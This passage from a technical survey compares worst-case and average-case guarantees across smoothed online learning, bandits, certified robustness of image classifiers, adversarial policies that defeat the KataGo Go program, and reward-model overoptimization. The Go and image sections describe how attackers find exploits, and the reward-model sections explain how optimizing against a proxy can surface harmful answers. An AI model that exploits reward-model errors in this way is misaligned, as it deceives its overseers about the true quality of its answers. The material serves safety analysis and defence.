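The algorithm in the proof is not practical. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the bound on the cover's size is about $10^{76}$ rules. Researchers therefore look for learners that use a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a given data set, which is roughly what ordinary training does.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{dT\sqrt M}$ with one call to such a subroutine per round. It also proves that any algorithm whose running time is well below $\sqrt{dM}$ must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{dM}}$. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar gap for learners that must commit to a rule before seeing the input. The number of rounds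 these learners need grows with $\log M$, but their computing time grows at least as fast as $\sqrt M$.

These results all assume that the learner knows $\mu$ or can sample from it. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, proved that without either, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{dTM}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner can't tell which parts of the input space matter, so it doesn't know which rules it can safely treat as the same. For some class of VC dimension 1, an adversary with $M=100$ can force about 830 mistakes in a million rounds, even though a rule fits the labels perfectly. The learner that knew $\mu$ made at most 28 mistakes on thresholds.

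*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary labels that doesn't need $\mu$, $M$ or the number of rounds as input. In each round it adds fresh Gaussian noise to its record of past examples and picks the rule that best fits the result. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{TM}$.

The table compares these results for a million rounds, $d=10$ and $M=10{,}000$, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

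| Inputs and learner | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random inputs | $\sqrt{dT}$ | 3,200 |
| Capped adversary, $\mu$ known, unlimited computing | $\sqrt{dT\ln M}$ | 9,600 |
| Capped adversary, $\mu$ known, efficient | $\sqrt{dT\sqrt M}$ | 32,000 |
| Capped adversary, $\mu$ unknown, unlimited computing | $\sqrt{dTM}$ | 320,000 |
| Capped adversary, $\mu$ unknown, efficient | $d\sqrt{TM}$ | 1,000,000 |
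| Unrestricted adversary, infinite Littlestone dimension | $T/2$ or more | 500,000 |

A regret bound of a million over a million rounds guarantees nothing, so the efficient algorithm's bound is useful only with more rounds or a smaller $M$.

Some limit of this kind is necessary as well as sufficient. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) replace $M\mu(A)$ with $\rho(\mu(A))$, where $\rho$ is any increasing function that tends to zero as its argument does. They prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable if and only if the adversary's distributions satisfy such a condition. Without it, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the adversary can hit with at least some fixed probability. The adversary can then order these regions and carry out the halving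 attack on them.

### A simulator in place of a cap

A cap applies to each round separately, so it rules out processes in which one input nearly determines the next. If a temperature never changes by more than 0.001 between readings, the next reading lies in a window of length 0.002, and $M$ must be at least 500 relative to a uniform reference. Slower changes require a larger $M$, even though no adversary is choosing the readings.

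Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, proposed a different limit in June 2026. Nature draws the whole sequence of inputs from a distribution $P^\star$ before the first round, and each input may depend on the others in any way whatsoever. The learner has a simulator that generates complete sequences from an approximate distribution $P$. The error of the simulator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P)$, the average over real sequences of the logarithm of $P^\star/P$. If the labels fit a rule in the class, a learner that draws $N$ simulated sequences has expected regret of at most the order of

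$$d\log T+\frac{dT}{N}+d\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{T}{\log(1+N/T)}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a perfect simulator and $N=T$, this is about $d\log T$, as good as for independent inputs. The learner uses the simulated sequences to build a finite cover, then weights the rules in it much as Hedge does. However, small errors in the simulator greatly increase the number of simulated sequences needed. If the divergence is 1, getting the last term down to 1% of $T$ takes about $10^{30}$ simulated sequences per round, ignoring constants. This trade-off is provably essentially the best possible.

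If the learner has a simulator that can continue from any given history, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT(1+\mathrm{KL})}$, the learner runs in polynomial time, and the labels no longer have to fit a rule in the class.

The basic results also assume that a fixed function, chosen before nature draws the inputs, determines every label. To see why this matters, consider a version of the midpoint attack in which nature starts at 0.5 and tosses a coin before each later round to decide whether to move to the midpoint on the left or right. The learner can simulate this process perfectly. If each label may depend on the next toss, the labels can always place $\theta$ in the half that nature is about to enter, and the learner errs half the time. If $\theta$ is fixed first, each toss has an even chance of leading away from it. Once that happens, the learner knows every later label, so on average it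 can err in only about two rounds.

If the simulator can continue from a given history, labels may also depend on past inputs and predictions, but not on future inputs. In every version, the inputs can't depend on the learner's predictions, so the framework suits weather or a physical system better than a user who adjusts each query after seeing the last answer, as in the attacks on streaming algorithms. A capped adversary may react to predictions and choose labels freely, so neither model is a special case of the other.

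Voitovych and colleagues also construct a universal simulator for any process that a computer can generate within a given polynomial time. It works without knowledge of the process, but its regret bound includes a factor of about $K^2 2^K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the process. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about $10^{34}$.

### Algorithms that aren't told the regime

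Other algorithms perform well whether the environment is random or adversarial, without knowing which it is. The usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and sees only the loss of the option it chose. If each option's losses come from a fixed distribution, regret can be as low as order $\log T$. If an adversary sets the losses, the lowest possible regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The UCB1 algorithm does well with random losses, but an adversary can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. Exp3 does well against an adversary but only slightly better when the losses are random.

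*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) was the first paper to combine the two guarantees. With two options, its algorithm tries both until one looks clearly better. It then mostly uses that one, but occasionally samples the other and checks whether the results still look random. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3. The algorithm's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in both regimes.

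Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed those factors with an algorithm that doesn't test which regime it is in. It picks options at random, with each option's probability falling roughly as the inverse square of the gap between its estimated total loss and the lowest one. If an option is worse by $\Delta$ per round, its probability in round $t$ is of order $1/(\Delta^2t)$, so it is used about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times over $T$ rounds. In their experiments, when average losses shifted over time but the difference between options stayed the same, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling, another popular method, grew at nearly the worst possible rate, while that of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

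The same algorithm handles limited corruption, where losses are random except that an adversary may change them by a total of at most $C$. Its regret remains logarithmic when $C$ is small. This setting is a bandit counterpart of the semi-random models described earlier.

Adapting to the regime weakens the guarantee against an adaptive adversary, one that reacts to the learner. Zimmert and Seldin bound pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the option that is best on average rather than the one that turns out best. They cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on random losses can also have optimal expected regret against such an adversary.

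These algorithms don't help when a single error is irreversible, so low regret is reassuring only in low-stakes settings. They learn from losses, and they must keep trying options that look bad in case the environment changes. With $\Delta=0.1$ and a million rounds, they would use the worse option about $\ln T/\Delta^2 \approx 1{,}400$ times. If each use had a one in 1,000 chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one would be about 75%. An adversary could also imitate random losses for 999,999 rounds and cause a disaster in the last one. Every check would have passed, and because the theory assumes losses between 0 and 1, the disaster would add at most 1 to the regret.

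For an irreversible failure, the relevant quantity is the probability that it ever happens. If a fixed system fails with probability $\varepsilon$ on reference inputs, a cap of $M$ limits the probability of any failure in $T$ rounds to $TM\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion, $M=1{,}000$ and 100,000 rounds, the bound is 10%. To use this bound, a developer has to justify a value of $M$ before deployment.

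## Image classifiers and Go programs: strong on average, beaten by search

Someone who can edit an image file can set every pixel exactly, so no density-ratio cap applies to them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. An altered photograph usually looks the same as the original to a person. Attackers typically find the change with the same procedure used to train the network, but they adjust the pixels to increase the error instead of adjusting the network to reduce it.

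In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier that correctly labelled 94% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to 3% of its range, it labelled only about 1% correctly.

### A rare error can be a near one

Many researchers were surprised that such accurate classifiers misclassified images so close to ordinary photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these misclassified images are about as close as one should expect, given how often the same classifiers fail on images with random noise.

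A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of $n=150{,}528$ numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose that the classifier is wrong about everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the photograph, a region that mathematicians call a half-space. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most $t$, the error rate under noise is

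$$\mu=1-\Phi(d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1%, $d$ is $2.33\sigma$.

The squared length of the noise is the sum of $n$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt n=388\sigma$. A typical noisy copy is therefore 167 times as far from the photograph as the nearest error is, yet the classifier gets 99 noisy copies in 100 right. Random noise almost never points in the direction of the nearest error, but an attacker can choose that direction.

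Reducing the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. Cutting the rate ten-million-fold, to one error in a billion noisy copies, puts the nearest error $6.0\sigma$ away, which is only 2.6 times as far for an attacker to move.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, most distances were close to the prediction. One network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle, and those copies were at a distance of about 31 from the original. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is 0.246 from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for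 any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Part of the link follows from a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. No boundary keeps errors further away than a flat one. The theorem applies to noisy copies, so a clean photograph could in principle be further from any error. One network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits tolerated small changes better but did no better in noise.

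Noise tests also take much less computation than searching for attacks, and they could have exposed several bad defences early. Ford and colleagues tested a number of published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy on noisy images.

Even average accuracy depended on details that nobody had chosen to cause errors. One network classified 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 10% when the researchers used the compressed versions published in the benchmark, although people can hardly see the difference.

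### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Noise can also serve as a defence. In randomized smoothing, a program runs a classifier $f$ on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Unlike the measurement error in smoothed analysis, this noise comes from the program itself, so the developer knows exactly how large it is.

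Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. If $f$ returns the winning answer with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

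The proof identifies the worst case for a given change $\delta$ among all classifiers that return the winning answer with probability $p$. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all its wrong answers on the side the attacker is moving towards. After the change, it still returns the winning answer with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. This is above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$, so the vote has the same winner.

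With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5\times2.33\approx1.16$, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 can move one value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 levels each. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph moves each by less than one level.

The radius is the same $2.33\sigma$ as before. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error of $f$ is at exactly this distance. A less regular $f$ may have isolated errors much closer to the image, but they don't change the result of the vote. Randomized smoothing therefore turns an average-case fact about $f$, its success rate under noise, into a worst-case guarantee for $g$ within a stated distance.

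There is no guarantee beyond that distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p$ would give a different answer. An attacker doesn't have to keep the change small in Euclidean distance, because turning or shifting a photograph slightly can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts while leaving its content plain to any viewer.

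Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the certificate doesn't depend on the answer being right. A classifier that ignored its input and gave the same answer 75% of the time would get a radius of $0.67\sigma$ on every image. An adversarial example can get a certificate too, and the radius then only shows how far the attacker's image is from getting a different label. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and suggest restricting who can see the certificates. They think current certificates may amount to "security theater". This criticism seems fair when a developer presents a certificate as proof of security, but less so when the safety case states the set of changes it covers and argues separately that attackers will stay inside that set.

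The probability $p$ is estimated by running the network repeatedly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that tight bounds typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. Even if 100,000 runs all agree, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that the other answers have a combined probability below 3 in 100,000. That limits the radius to about $4.0\sigma$, or $3.4\sigma$ with 10,000 runs. The guarantee covers every permitted change to the image, but it holds only at the confidence level of the estimate.

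### Certified accuracy since 2019

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys detail. The classifier they used for radius 3 labeled only 44% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% for the one used for radius 0.5.

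In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues obtained correct, certified labels for 71% of images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. They passed each noisy copy of an image through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The remaining 29% of images had no correct, certified label at that radius, which is large enough to change a single colour value by half its range.

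More recent methods improve on this in different ways:

- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned-up copies differ from real photographs. They trained the classifier on the copies that confused it most, and reported the best certified accuracy to date on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.
- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose a separate noise level for each image. An attacker might alter an image so that the program picks a different level, so the choice of level needs its own certificate, and the smaller of the two radii counts. On ImageNet this gave gains of 8.6% to 17.1% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, for about 60% more computing.
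- Lin and colleagues replaced the thousands of noisy runs with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certificate is only as good as the approximation.
- *LipNeXt* (2026) uses no noise. Its networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes. It extended this approach to networks with billions of parameters and beat earlier methods of its kind on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

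### Right on most changes, but not all

A developer might accept a few errors near each image if they are rare enough. Robey and colleagues call a classifier $h$ probabilistically robust at an image $x$ with label $y$ if

$$\Pr_{\delta}[h(x+\delta)=y]\ge 1-\rho,$$

where $\delta$ is a random change within a set limit and $\rho$ is a small tolerance. This is a high-probability guarantee around each image.

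They proposed it as a compromise, because training against the worst change makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. In a simplified model with two Gaussian clusters of data in $d$ dimensions, they proved that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any positive $\rho$, but doesn't shrink for $\rho=0$. This again follows from the geometry of the half-space, because hardly any random change points towards the boundary in high dimensions.

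Their results on CIFAR-10 show what is lost in the compromise. The second column of figures counts images that the classifier labelled correctly under at least 99% of random changes. In adversarial training, developers train the network on images that an attack has altered.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
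| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (the best of five methods under attack) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |

The probabilistic method was the best of the three against random changes and reduced accuracy very little, but it gave no protection against an attacker. Lowering $\rho$ increased protection but reduced accuracy. The method suits a camera with a noisy sensor, because nobody chooses the noise. *PRBench* (2025) now provides a standard benchmark for this property, but a high score on random changes is not evidence that a model resists attacks.

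### A losing pattern in a superhuman Go program

Go programs seem more likely than image classifiers to be strong in the worst case, because the best ones train by playing against themselves and so always face an opponent that is trying to win. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

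Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions the search explores per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

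The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They trained an adversary, a much smaller network, on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It reached positions where KataGo passed too early and ended the game while behind on points. After the team added a rule that prevented such passes, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

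Training the adversary again, this time against the patched program, produced a different attack. KataGo builds a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and loses it to the adversary. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues put the compute used to train the adversary at 14% of KataGo's, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%.

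Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but people can copy its method to beat much stronger programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other players have used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. An attacker therefore needs no access to the program beyond being able to play against it.

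### Three defences against the ring

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, and two defences of their own, by training new adversaries against each one.

For their second defence, they alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that working from small patches might be why KataGo misjudged large rings.

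| Defended program | New attack | KataGo visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
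| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The high compute figure for the transformer doesn't indicate robustness, because Tseng and colleagues had trained that program for only 563 GPU days, compared with tens of thousands for the others.

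The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the arms race appears to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, since the original KataGo beat the final version the arms race produced in 66% of games.

Each defended program did well against adversaries its developers had fixed in advance but badly against a new one that had trained on its moves. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a program might become fully robust if developers could generate many more kinds of attack with little compute, or if it kept learning while opponents probed it.

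An amateur could avoid virtually all of these losses, so they did not come from the difficulty of Go. In the ring attacks, an amateur could do so by capturing the small group inside the ring first. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could step in and reliably do much better. All the defended programs failed this standard. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a later design that mixes convolution with transformer layers. This design was more robust to ring positions in its developers' tests but, as Tseng and colleagues note, still vulnerable.

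### Rings in ordinary games

The evidence that ordinary play rarely exposes this weakness is indirect. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. But nobody had counted how often the weakness appeared in games, and a player who saw KataGo misevaluate a ring once might have dismissed it. After the attack became public, online players looked for and found more ring positions that KataGo misevaluated.

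One could check this directly by running KataGo on an archive of human games and counting the rings it misjudges. If 100,000 games contained none, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 in 100,000 games. The adversary produced a fatal ring in about 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, so it would have raised the rate more than 30,000-fold. A Go opponent chooses half of the moves, with no noise added, and the rules imply no useful limit on how strongly it can select for positions that KataGo misjudges.

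Whether an average-case claim about KataGo was adequate therefore depended on who was playing. It was adequate for an amateur reviewing club games, because the positions came from people trying to play good Go and a mistake led to one piece of bad advice. It was reasonable for a program on a public server until the attack appeared in November 2022. After that, anyone could learn the strategy, although KataGo had not changed. It would have been inadequate from the start in a tournament for money, because opponents could have practised against their own copy for as long as they liked.

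A tournament organizer could have discovered this beforehand by paying someone to search for a winning strategy. On one graphics processor, the search took about 20 days for the passing attack and about six years for the ring attack. A few hundred processors could do the longer search in a week or two. More games between KataGo and strong, honest opponents would mainly have confirmed how well it plays.

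## Reward models: how much selection a guarantee survives

The people who searched for KataGo's mistakes wanted it to lose. Developers of language models search for good answers, and they can turn up harmful ones in the process. To guide the search they usually train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores $r$ that fit their choices. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

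$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points 95%.

A reward model approximates people's judgement from a limited number of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about unusual answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A developer may know how often the language model gave harmful answers before selection, but the safety case also needs a limit on how far selection can raise that rate.

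### Best-of-n selection has a cap

Suppose the language model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$. The best of $n$ answers can be harmful only if at least one of the $n$ is, so

$$\Pr[\text{chosen answer is harmful}]\le 1-(1-p)^n\le np.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $n=1{,}000$, the chosen answer is harmful at most about one time in a thousand. The same argument works for any other event and any reward model, even one written by an adversary. In the terms used for online prediction, the density ratio of best-of-n answers to the model's ordinary answers is at most $M=n$.

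Over 100,000 queries, the worst possible reward model would select about 100 harmful answers. Without selection, the chance of getting at least one would be 10%. The cap covers only the choice among answers. If users can also make any kind of prompt up to 100 times more common than it was in testing, the two caps multiply, and a harmful-answer rate of one in a million can become one in ten.

### The same selection measured by KL divergence

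Reinforcement learning has no $n$, so developers usually track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original one instead. Here, that is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers.

For best-of-n selection, it is easy to calculate. An answer that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of all answers wins only if the other $n-1$ samples score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

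$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 5.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) for $n=1{,}000$.

Now suppose a developer knows only this figure and not how the selection worked. The harmful answers may then have any probability $q$ that satisfies

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le 5.9.$$

When $p$ is one in a million, the largest such $q$ is about 48%. A model could reach that value by making every harmful answer about 480,000 times more likely and every other answer about half as likely.

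| Harmful answers before selection | Limit from a cap of 1,000 | Limit from a KL divergence of 5.9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 23% |

Making the original model a million times safer barely improves the KL limit. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a thousand when the original model's rate is one in a million, the developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.0059 nats, a thousandth of what best-of-1,000 sampling produces.

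The two measures differ so much because a cap limits the largest increase in probability, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of the increases. In best-of-1,000 selection, the largest logarithm is 6.9 and the average is close to it, at 5.9. But an average of 5.9 is also possible when a few answers become hundreds of thousands of times more likely. Reinforcement learning would make harmful answers that much more likely only if the reward model scored them highly, but a developer who reports only a KL divergence has not ruled this out.

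### Where true quality peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how selection affects the real quality of answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

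The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

| Method | Peak at $d=$ | Gold score at the peak | Gain all gone at |
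|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

If the gain from best-of-n selection peaked at 4 nats ($n\approx150$), for example, it would vanish at 16 nats ($n\approx24$ million). In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy and $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

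Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. From $n=100$ to $n=1{,}000$, its top answer was a tornado, which the gold model scored well below average. At $n=30{,}000$, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is evidently a proxy too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

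Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score, however large the gain.

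The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, when GPT-4 judges the quality of the outputs.

These results all concern average quality. The average gold score could keep rising while one answer in 100,000 became dangerous. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models were too weak to do.

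### When rare errors are enormous

To keep the trained model close to the original, a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of their KL divergence from the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward occasionally has enormous errors.

Write the proxy score as $V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. Suppose $X$ exceeds any $t\ge1$ with probability $1/t^2$, which makes it heavy-tailed: large errors are rare, but not exponentially so. Training could raise the probability of an error above $t$ from $1/t^2$ to $10/t$. That adds about 10 points or more to the average score, because an error of at least $t$ now occurs $10/t$ of the time. The cost is roughly

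$$\frac{10}{t}\big(\ln(10t)-1\big)$$

nats, or 0.08 for $t=1{,}000$ and 0.00015 for $t=1$ million. By aiming for rarer and larger errors, training can get the same gain in score for almost no penalty. The true value hardly changes, because 99.999% of answers come from almost the same distribution as before.

If $X$ followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such light-tailed errors, optimization does increase the true value, provided the true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

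Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but a sample of that size reveals little about errors rarer than about one in 5,000. So they searched for text with an extreme score. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and added only about 0.02 to the average score. This is reassuring about those two models, but they caution that later reward models may have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

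In the theorem, the true value stays near its original level, which is a milder outcome than the paper's title suggests. A safety case also has to consider the few answers with enormous errors. In the example with $t=1$ million, about one query in 100,000 would get such an answer, and the theorem doesn't rule out that answer being disastrous.

A developer can prevent the failure by limiting the scores to a fixed range. In theory, this also caps how much reinforcement learning can raise the probability of any answer. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal trained model gives $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. If all scores lie within a range of width $W$, no answer becomes more than $e^{W/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was under the original model. For $W=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$,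 that is about 22,000 times. Actual training only approximates the ideal model, so the developer would still have to check whether the cap held.

### How much optimization the data support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimize with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average true reward can rise by at most

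$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2sm)\}},$$

where $s$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$ when $s=1$. With 300,000 comparisons, any KL divergence beyond 13 nats is wasted, because the developer can't use the comparisons to tell which of the remaining answers are better. If only one answer in 1,000 is relevant to each prompt, the limit falls to about 6 nats.

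They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n selection up to $n=8{,}192$. With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm.

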